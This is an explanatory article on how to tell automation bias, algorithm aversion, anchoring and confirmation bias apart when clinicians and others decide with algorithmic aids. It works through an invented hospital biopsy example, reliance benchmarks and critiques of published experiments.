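# Telling biases caused by algorithmic decision aids from biases of human judgement in general

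## How people decide with software, and what their errors are called

Doctors, pilots, loan officers and security analysts now make many of their decisions with a *decision aid*, which is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, alert or draft but leaves the final decision to them. A decision in which the person must accept, change or reject the aid's proposal is a *human-in-the-loop decision*. The person and the software often catch each other's errors, as intended. But people sometimes follow an aid that is wrong or ignore one that is right, and researchers have coined names for these errors that attribute them to the software. That is sometimes correct, but in other cases the person would have made the same error with the same advice from a colleague, or with no advice at all.

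The running example is an invented hospital where doctors called readers work through a daily list of patients who may have a tumour. For each scan, a decision aid recommends "biopsy" or "no biopsy". A "biopsy" recommendation triggers an alert on the screen. "No biopsy" appears only as an entry in the list, which for a busy reader is much like getting no message. The reader can also look at the scan itself, the patient's earlier scans and the medical record, and makes the final decision. A needless biopsy causes the patient pain and worry, and missing a tumour can be fatal.

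### An error, a bias, and a biased machine

A single error is poor evidence of a bias. If a reader clears a scan and the patient turns out to have cancer, the tumour may have been one that looks harmless to everyone. Philosophers use the word "bias" in at least two ways (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). On a functional account, a bias is an assumption that lets people draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and it need not be a fault. On a norm-theoretic account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. The norm-theoretic sense is the useful one for judging a decision process.

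Suppose a reader wrongly orders ten biopsies and wrongly omits ten. If these errors are unrelated to what the aid recommended, the reader is inaccurate. If nearly all of them coincide with the aid's own errors, the reader may be using the aid badly, although a reader who sensibly trusts a good aid will also share some of its errors. Reliance therefore has to be judged by how much was reasonable given what the reader could know, which the patient's eventual diagnosis does not settle.

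The aid can have a bias of its own. If its developers trained it mostly on images from new scanners, it may underrate tumours on images from an old one. This skew in the output is called *algorithmic bias*, and it is separate from bias in the person who uses the output. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, complain that medicine has given much more attention to skewed algorithms than to their users. They also once use "algorithmic bias" to mean people's reluctance to follow algorithms. A careful user who cannot notice the skew will pass it on without being biased, and a user can rely too much on an aid whose output is not skewed.

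### What the errors are called

*Automation bias* is relying on an automated aid more than the evidence available to the user warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on an aid's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. For example, the aid recommends a biopsy for a shadow that earlier scans show has not changed in six years, and the radiologist orders it. An *omission error* is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, even though other evidence called for action. For example, the aid does not flag a shadow that has doubled in size since last year, and the radiologist moves on to the next patient.

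The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s. In that decade, an automated checklist in a simulated cockpit led pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, applied the term to errors that pilots and students made when they used automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A later study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues still called automation bias "a recently documented factor". Their definition includes an explanation, that people save effort by letting the aid look for information for them. Other researchers include a different explanation in their definitions, excessive trust in the machine. Defining the bias by how much people rely on the aid leaves the cause open, which is an advantage when the cause is in dispute.

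In one experiment from that programme, reported in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target, reported waypoints and watched gauges. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and gave directives. They knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges were always right. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor also gave six directives that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Even so, the group with the monitor did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84.

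Skitka's experiment does not establish her conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings, because the comparison group had no adviser of any kind. It shows that students watched their gauges less carefully when an automated aid was monitoring the gauges too. A fellow student calling out the events might have had the same effect. The experiment offers no comparison for commission errors since, as Skitka points out, students without an aid had no wrong directives to follow. Later clinical studies also often compare people who have an aid with people who have none. In an experiment on electronic prescribing that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 120 final-year medical students with wrong advice on the screen made 65.8% more commission errors in simple cases and 33.3% more omission errors than students who had no aid.

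Researchers have since studied automation bias outside the cockpit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, reports the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It also describes similar patterns in everyday use, where people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted both their text and their own opinions towards the chatbot's suggestions. According to the report, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

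*Complacency* is closely related to automation bias. It means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. A complacent reader stops opening the earlier scans after a month in which the aid makes no visible mistake. Complacency describes slack monitoring, whereas automation bias describes the final decision, but the two overlap a lot. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias *weak* when the user never consults the contrary evidence, which they think resembles complacency, and *strong* when the user attends to the evidence and follows the aid anyway. A reader who opens the earlier scans, sees six years without change and still orders the biopsy shows strong automation bias.

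People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is better than the alternative. After one embarrassing false alarm, for example, a reader might reject the aid's next biopsy recommendation, which is correct, though she would have followed the same recommendation from a colleague. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the United States Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Both groups discounted correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study counts the first as algorithm aversion and the second as automation bias, and it measures only commission errors. A count of rejected correct advice does not, on its own, show why people rejected it, because it would also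 include readers who trust their own judgement over any advice, human or machine.

Two older terms from psychology also apply to decisions made without machines. *Anchoring* occurs when a previously seen value shifts a later estimate towards it, even if the value carries no information; psychologists have produced it with a number from a wheel of fortune. In the hospital, a reader who sees the previous patient's risk figure of 70% still on the screen estimates the present patient's risk higher than she otherwise would have, even though she knows the figure belongs to somebody else. *Confirmation bias* is seeking or crediting evidence that fits what one already believes and discounting the rest. A reader who suspects cancer because of the family history takes the aid's "biopsy" as proof and explains away its "no biopsy". An auditor might report automation bias after seeing only the cases where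 the aid wrongly advised "biopsy", or algorithm aversion after seeing only those where the reader rejected its "no biopsy", although the reader was following her own hunch in both.

These errors also occur together. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke warn that advice from an AI system can itself trigger anchoring and confirmation bias, by steering a doctor towards one view and then towards the evidence for it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-aided pathology, tries to separate automation bias from these other biases by counting only cases in which a wrong AI output overturns a correct first judgement. This gives a clean count of one kind of commission error but excludes anyone who saw the advice before forming a view.

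### Three possible origins of an error

The needless biopsy for the shadow that had not changed in six years was a commission error. That term describes what happened but not why, and at least three explanations fit.

Perhaps the reader gave the advice extra weight because she believed a machine had produced it, and would have checked the earlier scans if the same recommendation had come under a colleague's name. This would be a *label effect*, the change in reliance caused only by believing that advice came from a machine rather than a person. A label effect can raise or lower reliance, and algorithm aversion in the strict sense is one that lowers it.

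A *delivery effect* is an error caused by how aids typically give advice (silence as an all-clear, constant reliability, the same error repeated), whatever the user believes about the source. For example, a user may stop checking an aid that has been right for weeks, at every hour of the day. A human assistant who spoke up only on seeing something suspicious, and who was equally reliable every day, might have the same effect, but few human assistants work like that. One aid can also misread the same harmless pattern for every user in a building, whereas ten colleagues would not usually all misread it in the same way.

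A person using software may move towards its advice simply because it is advice. The *general advice effect* is the change in a judgement that the same advice would cause whatever its source. Studies reviewed by Kostick-Quenet and Gerke found that physicians at all levels of expertise often fail to dismiss wrong advice from computers, and also fail to dismiss it from humans. Anchoring belongs here too, because a number can shift an estimate towards it even when nobody offered it as advice.

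This way of sorting is not an established taxonomy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead groups causes by whether they lie with the user, the technical design or the organisation. The three origins used here also don't cover everything. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools that many of them did not think particularly reliable, because using them lowered their own professional risk. A reader who expects trouble for overruling the aid is in the same position, and her problem comes from the hospital's incentives.

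An error can also have several causes at once. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort and when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. Effort would presumably matter even if a person had made the suggestions. The link with attitudes looks more like a label effect, although a correlation cannot prove it.

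Invented numbers make the mixture easier to see. Show the scan with the unchanged shadow to 100 readers who get no advice, and 10 order a biopsy. Give another 100 the wrong recommendation under a colleague's name, and 25 do. Attribute the identical recommendation to a machine, and the figure is 30. Let it come from the aid itself, after weeks of steady and mostly silent service, and the figure is 45. On these numbers the general advice effect accounts for 15 needless biopsies, the label effect for 5 and the delivery effect for 15, while 10 would have happened anyway. (Real effects may interact, in which case the shares would not add up so neatly.)

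Sorting the errors by origin matters because each origin calls for a different remedy. To counter a label effect, the hospital can correct what readers believe about machines, for instance by showing them how often the aid and their colleagues are each wrong. In the example, that would prevent at most 5 biopsies in 100. To counter a delivery effect, the hospital can change how the aid gives its advice, such as by requiring readers to record a finding even where the aid gives no advice. To weaken the general advice effect, readers could write down their own judgement before they see any recommendation, including a colleague's.

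Measures that sound sensible can fail to reduce these errors. In a second experiment, Skitka found that teaching people about both kinds of error reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, while a prompt to "verify" on each directive changed neither. A hospital that blamed the machine for all 45 biopsies and replaced it with a colleague who gave the same wrong advice would still have 25.

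## First step: decide whether following the wrong advice was a bias at all

Suppose a reader judges a scan harmless, then sees that the aid recommends "biopsy", changes her mind and orders one. The tissue turns out to be healthy. Whether she showed automation bias in giving up her correct answer depends on how reasonable it was to change her mind, given what she knew at the time.

### How often the aid is right when the two disagree

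Suppose the reader, working alone, judges 75% of scans correctly, the aid judges 85% correctly, and she knows both figures. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the aid is as accurate on the scans she gets wrong as on those she gets right. There are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, one of them is right. The reader is wrong and the aid right on 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% of scans, and the reverse is true on 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%. The aid is therefore right in 0.2125 / (0.2125 + 0.1125), or about 65%, of their disagreements.

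A reader who knows nothing more about the scan should switch to the aid's answer every time they disagree, even though switching will be wrong 35% of the time. If she switched in only 65% of disagreements, to match the odds, she would be choosing the less likely answer in the rest.

Readers usually know more about a particular scan than their average accuracy reflects. Suppose that on this scan the reader has seen six years of unchanged images and is 95% sure that it is harmless, and that she is well calibrated, so she is right on 95% of the scans about which she feels this sure. By the same calculation, the aid is right and she is wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% of such cases, while she is right and the aid is wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%. The aid is therefore right in only 23% of such disagreements, and switching to its answer is a mistake even when that answer turns out to be correct.

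This is the benchmark of *justified reliance*, the degree of reliance that is best given what the user knew about the aid, the case and their own accuracy. The two calculations fit together if the reader's 75% is itself an average. Imagine 800 scans, on half of which she is 95% sure and on half only 55% sure:

| | Reader 95% sure | Reader 55% sure | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 400 | 400 | 800 |
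| Disagreements with the aid | 74 | 186 | 260 |
| Aid right | 17 | 153 | 170 |
| Reader right | 57 | 33 | 90 |

Her best policy is to keep her own answer in the 74 disagreements where she is sure and switch to the aid's answer in the other 186. She then gets 720 scans right, more than the aid alone (680) or she alone (600). Even so, she replaces 33 correct judgements with wrong advice and rejects correct advice 17 times.

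Many researchers would count all 50 of those cases against her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the usual definitions of over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct first decision after receiving wrong advice, as happened with the 33 scans.

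Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also give a cause for the pattern, listing automation bias as the bias that facilitates it. They treat people as free of automation bias if those people reject wrong advice more often than they give up a correct answer to follow it. A reader who knew only the two averages would be right to follow the aid in every disagreement, but would fail that test completely by doing so. An auditor needs counts like these to describe what happened, but they don't show that anybody reasoned badly.

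### What changes the answer

The figure of 65% is an average over two kinds of disagreement. If half of the patients have a tumour, it holds for both kinds. If only 10% have one, and the reader's 75% and the aid's 85% accuracy apply equally to sick and healthy patients, then whichever of the two reports a tumour in a disagreement is probably wrong. The aid is right only 17% of the time when it recommends "biopsy" against the reader's judgement, but 94% of the time when it recommends "no biopsy" against her judgement.

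The reader and the aid may also make correlated errors, because they use much the same features. Suppose both are wrong on 10% of scans, rather than the 3.75% expected if their errors were independent. The reader is then wrong alone on 15% of scans and the aid alone on 5%, so the aid is right in 75% of disagreements. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following whichever is more accurate. They also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 87.5% of the time in this example.

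Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this problem using overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the two sources are equally good, a rational person gives each a weight of 1/(1 + overlap), so with complete overlap each counts for half. Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. In their model, a more capable AI can then make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to double-count. A reader worried by a shadow double-counts it if she treats a "biopsy" recommendation based on the same shadow as a separate finding, whether the recommendation comes from the aid or a colleague.

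The relative harm of the two errors can also reverse the verdict. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worth ordering whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the case where half of the patients have a tumour, an ordinary reader who favours a biopsy against the aid's advice faces a 35% chance of a tumour, so she should order one even though the aid is probably right. The reader who is 95% sure that a scan is harmless should follow the aid's advice to order a biopsy, because the advice raises the chance of a tumour to 23%, well above 9%. Most of the biopsies she orders on this basis will prove needless, but she is still right to order them.

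Finally, the reader may have been given a wrong accuracy figure. Suppose the hospital tells her that the aid is 85% accurate, but it is only 58% accurate on this hospital's patients. It is then right in about 32% of disagreements, so she will do harm by switching to its answer. Switching was still correct given what she knew, and the fault lies with the figure and whoever supplied it.

### An experiment on "anchoring bias"

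In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) deliberately overstated an AI's accuracy to participants. They recruited 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. For each student, the workers saw ten facts, such as past failures, absences and the parents' education, along with the prediction of a simple statistical model, which the researchers called the AI. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the 15 practice cases to match that figure. Its true accuracy on new students was 66.5%. The researchers also reversed eight correct predictions in the 36 test cases, so the advice participants saw there was right only 58.3% of the time.

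Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case, in randomly ordered blocks. On the eight reversed predictions, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. Rastogi and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that people anchor on the AI's answer and that more time helps them move away from it.

Their second experiment had 479 participants, who could see three facts that the AI lacked. The AI was right 60% of the time, unaided people 61.9%, and the four groups given its advice between 61% and 61.9%. When the AI was wrong, the advised groups did much worse than unaided people. When it was wrong and had low confidence, unaided people scored 61.8% and the advised groups between 36% and 44%. The researchers attributed this harm to anchoring bias.

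Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that using information is not a bias merely because the information makes a decision worse. The participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate and had watched it perform at that level. They would have had to ignore the AI completely to match unaided people on the cases where it was wrong. Collins adds that the advised groups did better than unaided people where the AI was right, as one would expect of anyone who gives the advice some weight.

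The benchmark supports him on the second experiment. Someone who is right 62% of the time and believes the AI is right 85% of the time should expect the AI to be right in 78% of their disagreements (again assuming independent errors). At the AI's true accuracy, the figure was about 48%, so people would be right about equally often whether they followed the AI or ignored it, as the overall scores confirm.

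The eight reversed predictions are a harder test for Collins, because Rastogi and colleagues chose cases in which participants should have had the knowledge to spot the error. But these were cases of medium difficulty, in which the correct answer had a probability of between 60% and 80% under the statistical model. If a participant used the facts as well as the model did and was 80% sure, the top of that range, an AI with 85% accuracy would still be right in 59% of her disagreements with it. Participants who followed the reversed predictions were therefore making a reasonable bet on the information they had.

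The researchers' definition of anchoring bias is sound. Under it, a person is biased if they give the AI's output more weight than it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. But the researchers measured how often people agreed with the AI, which increases with justified trust as well as with bias, and they did not work out how much agreement would have been right.

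The effect of the time limit is better evidence for their side. Participants had heard the same things about the AI in every block, so their belief in the 85% cannot by itself explain why they caught more errors in 25 seconds than in 10. They evidently failed to use some of their knowledge when hurried. But a person with 10 seconds to weigh ten facts has a less reliable opinion of her own and ought to rely on the AI more. Rastogi and colleagues partly concede this by describing insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between time and accuracy. The estimate is also imprecise, with each extra second raising disagreement by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points.

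Collins has therefore shown that the experiments do not establish a bias, but this does not rule one out. Some participants may have been nearly certain that a reversed prediction was wrong and followed it anyway. To find them, the researchers would have needed each person's answer and confidence before the advice appeared. One result does suggest that people respond sensibly to better information. Of two groups with the same time limits, the one that saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high scored 43.8% on the wrong low-confidence predictions, and the other scored 37.5%.

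### Following too often, and following on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the benchmark into a measure. It considers only cases in which the person and the AI first gave different answers, because when they agree nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. The *reliance level* is the share of those cases in which the final decision follows the AI. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the one with the better expected payoff. People over-rely if their level is higher than the appropriate one and under-rely if it is lower. Because the measure is based on payoffs, a missed tumour can count as worse than a needless biopsy.

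Guo and colleagues then divide people's losses into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases. In the example of the 800 scans, the appropriate level of reliance is to follow the aid in 186 of the 260 disagreements, or 72%. A second reader who also followed it in 186 disagreements, but picked them at random, would have no reliance loss. Yet she would get only about 657 scans right, compared with 720 under the best policy, and would do worse than a reader who followed the aid every time.

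Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and others had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was best, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions.

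A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The AI was right on 75% of cases, and the experimental conditions changed how often participants followed its advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Collins noticed the same pattern in the results of Rastogi and colleagues, where whatever made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often. A hospital that only makes its readers more sceptical of the aid should therefore expect fewer errors from following wrong advice and more from rejecting right advice.

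The measure needs adjusting before anyone uses it to assign blame, because its ideal decision-maker knows the true accuracies. Participants who believed an inflated figure would show a reliance loss even if they had drawn the right conclusion from it. An auditor should use the figure the reader was working from to judge the reader, and the true figure to judge the whole process, including the people who gave the reader the inflated one.

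### Evidence that the reader could have used

The calculations so far take the reader's confidence as given, but it depends on what she has looked at. A reader who never opens the earlier scans may be only 55% sure, and at 55% she is right to follow the aid. Any mistake she made came earlier, when she decided not to open them.

Jovchevski and colleagues accordingly count following wrong advice as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that a person with the expertise her role requires could, with her best effort, have recognised that it contradicted the aid. If the earlier scans are in the system but take ten minutes to load, and sixty patients are waiting, a reader who follows the aid's wrong advice does not show automation bias on their account, because the unreasonable workload the hospital has given her made the evidence inaccessible.

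This condition matters mostly for weak automation bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence. To establish it, an auditor has to show that checking was feasible and worth the effort. Strong automation bias, in which the user has seen the evidence and defers anyway, is harder to distinguish from good sense. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the pathologists replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

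By the benchmark, this conclusion is premature. The pathologists did not know the outcomes when they switched, so the 38 bad switches can't be judged separately from the 29 good ones. The fair question is whether switching tended to make their judgements worse. If switching were as likely to help as to hurt, chance would often produce a split of 38 to 29.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it may be rational for a person who lacks confidence in her own judgement to defer. They reply that self-confidence is not part of what makes trust well calibrated, and give the example of a loan officer who thinks, but is not confident, that a small-business applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few such applicants, but he defers to it anyway because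 it has usually served him well.

By the benchmark, the officer seems biased, because he used the system's general accuracy when he knew that it would be lower for this applicant. If the system is right on 85% of all applicants but on only 55% of those with irregular incomes, an officer who is just 60% sure of his own view should keep it, because the system will be right in only 45% of such disagreements. So strong automation bias exists, and it can occur in people who are unsure of themselves. Confidence still matters, though, since an officer who was only 50% sure should have deferred even to a system with 55% accuracy. Whether the applicant repaid the loan does not matter, because the officer reasoned just as badly either way. Jovchevski and colleagues, by contrast, call him biased if his decision proves incorrect.

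Jovchevski and colleagues name two common explanations of automation bias. In the *cognitive-heuristic account*, people follow the machine's advice to save effort, which can explain why a reader doesn't open the earlier scans. In the *overtrust account*, people trust the machine too much, which can also explain why a reader who does open the scans still defers to the machine, because she assumes it is more accurate than she is.

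The two accounts lead to different predictions about a human adviser. If readers are saving effort, they should be equally careless with a colleague whose advice is as convenient and reliable, and making the earlier scans quicker to open should reduce errors whether the adviser is a person or a machine. If readers overrate machines simply because they are machines, errors should become rarer when the same advice comes under a colleague's name. But overtrust can also grow out of a long run of good experience, so a reader could come to overtrust a colleague too.

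Each of these explanations may be right for a different kind of workplace. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-workers found that a belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong directives when all the contrary information was in plain view. When people had to make an effort to get that information, the belief mattered much less and their vigilance mattered more.

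### Whether people rely too much or too little

The largest reviews suggest that people, if anything, follow machines too little, although reports of automation bias can give the opposite impression. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The results are standardised differences, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was.

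In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In an ordinary choice task, anyone who accepted every recommendation would have matched the AI exactly. So where the AI outperformed people but the two together did worse than the AI alone, people's departures from its advice did more harm than good. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design on classifying pictures of birds, people did better than the AI (81% against 73%), and the two together did better still (90%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

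People who do worse than the AI have not necessarily followed it too seldom. The reader who picked her 186 disagreements at random also did worse than the aid, although she followed it exactly as often as she should have. The results also varied greatly between experiments and may not carry over to working life.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Still, the two reviews have few papers in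 common, so their agreement is some evidence for the findings.

More direct evidence comes from studies that record people's judgement before and after the advice. Campagner and colleagues collected counts from seven clinical studies of this kind. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Clinical task | Disagreements | AI right | Clinician switched to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 507 | 56% | 13% |
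| Heart tracings (ECG) | 256 | 68% | 32% |
| Spinal X-rays | 97 | 48% | 44% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 1,510 | 68% | 30% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 931 | 57% | 26% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 1,154 | 45% | 27% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 2,572 | 42% | 53% |

In four of the studies (knee MRI, heart tracings, bleeding potential and inflammatory lesions), the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. When the clinicians disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 68% to 87% of the time, and they were usually wrong to do so. Campagner and colleagues describe these four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their counts don't fit that description well, because the clinicians overruled the AI in most disagreements and should have done so less often.

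In the colorectal study, clinicians chose well when to follow the AI. It was right in 60% of the disagreements where they switched to its answer and in only 21% of those where they did not. The overall rates alone would suggest over-reliance, because clinicians switched in 53% of disagreements although the AI was right in only 42%. In all four studies with the stronger AI, the AI was simulated, and clinicians may have been justified in resisting it if they had little reason to think it better than themselves.

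Other recent work also finds too little reliance more often than too much. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues estimate that well-calibrated trust would add about 2.6 points for users of GPT-4o and almost nothing for users of the weaker model.

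*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar finding by Agarwal and others that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also overlooked how much those predictions relied on the same information as their own. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first got right. But when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the second figure rose above 10%.

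The average is therefore a poor guide to any one hospital, where readers may rely too little on the aid in most cases and far too much in a few. *Weight of advice* measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice. A low value does not show algorithm aversion, because people also tend to give too little weight to one another's advice. To find out whether people respond differently because the advice comes from a machine, researchers have to give them the same advice from a machine and from a person.

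## Second step: give the same advice under a different name

An experiment with mammograms shows what we can't learn without that comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

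The least experienced radiologists, who had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the moderately experienced group, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the very experienced group. Dratsch and colleagues concluded that radiologists at every level are prone to automation bias.

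The 60-point drop among the least experienced includes both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the help they got from correct ones. To take an invented figure, if they would have been right half the time without AI, correct suggestions helped them by 30 points and wrong ones hurt them by 30. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested anyone without AI, according to *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, a trade press article in Diagnostic Imaging.

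The experiment also cannot establish that it mattered whether the advice came from a machine. The least experienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. People with so little self-confidence would probably also defer to a senior colleague, and radiologists with ten years of practice would probably defer less to either. To test this, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed another group who saw the same 12 wrong suggestions but believed that a colleague had made them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, interprets the result as showing that radiologists are susceptible to incorrect advice when they are uncertain, and the design supports no stronger conclusion.

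Some later experiments include readings without AI but still don't test the same advice attributed to a colleague. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI system. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The false alarms therefore changed the inexperienced readers' judgement, but a colleague's false alarms might have done the same.

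Other researchers assume that the aid caused any error that matches its advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, classified an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count includes any mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

### Four groups

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its readers follow wrong recommendations because the recommendations come from software. It picks scans whose diagnoses it already knows. Every reader looks at each scan, records a first answer and says how sure she is. The hospital then randomly assigns readers to groups, shows each group something different, and asks everyone for a final answer.

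| Group | What readers see before the final answer |
|---|---|
| Second look | The scan again, with no advice |
| Colleague | A recommendation under a colleague's name |
| Software | The identical recommendation under the aid's name |
| Random number (numerical tasks only) | A number that readers know to be random |

The second-look group is needed because people change their minds even without advice. They notice something new, or they were guessing the first time. The general advice effect is the colleague group's rate of change minus the second-look group's, and the label effect is the software group's rate minus the colleague group's.

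In the *Stuck on Suggestions* experiment, pathologists made tumour-cell estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Few people would give exactly the same estimate after two weeks, even with no help. The experiment had no group that made both estimates alone, so we cannot tell how many of the changes for the worse were ordinary fluctuation.

People have no reason to move towards a number they know is random, so any systematic movement towards it is anchoring rather than advice taking. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor in four experiments. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than the advice, but the numbers still shifted their final judgements. Hütter and Fiedler also varied whether the adviser was a person or a computer, so their work comes close to the full design.

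In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) ran the central comparison with more than 1,100 people recruited online. Participants named the art period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a forum post was sarcastic, or whether somebody earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw advice, and answered again. Half saw a small picture of a person beside the advice, and half saw a small picture of a computer. In both cases, the advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. This design isolates the label effect, but it has no second-look group, so it cannot show how much of the change in either group's answers came from the advice.

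Vodrahalli and colleagues told both groups that their adviser was 80% accurate. An experiment on the label effect needs this step because people respond strongly to what they hear about an adviser's quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice if the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% if it was neutral and 48% if it suggested high quality. If the hospital described the aid as "85% accurate" and the colleague only as "a colleague", the accuracy figure alone could produce a large difference in how far people followed the advice.

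Leaving out the accuracy of both does not solve this, because readers will make their own assumptions about it. They may assume that software is better at measuring the size of a shadow and that a colleague is better at making sense of an unusual history, and they may be right. An experiment that does not state accuracy can still show how a name affects people in ordinary use, but it cannot show that the effect is unjustified.

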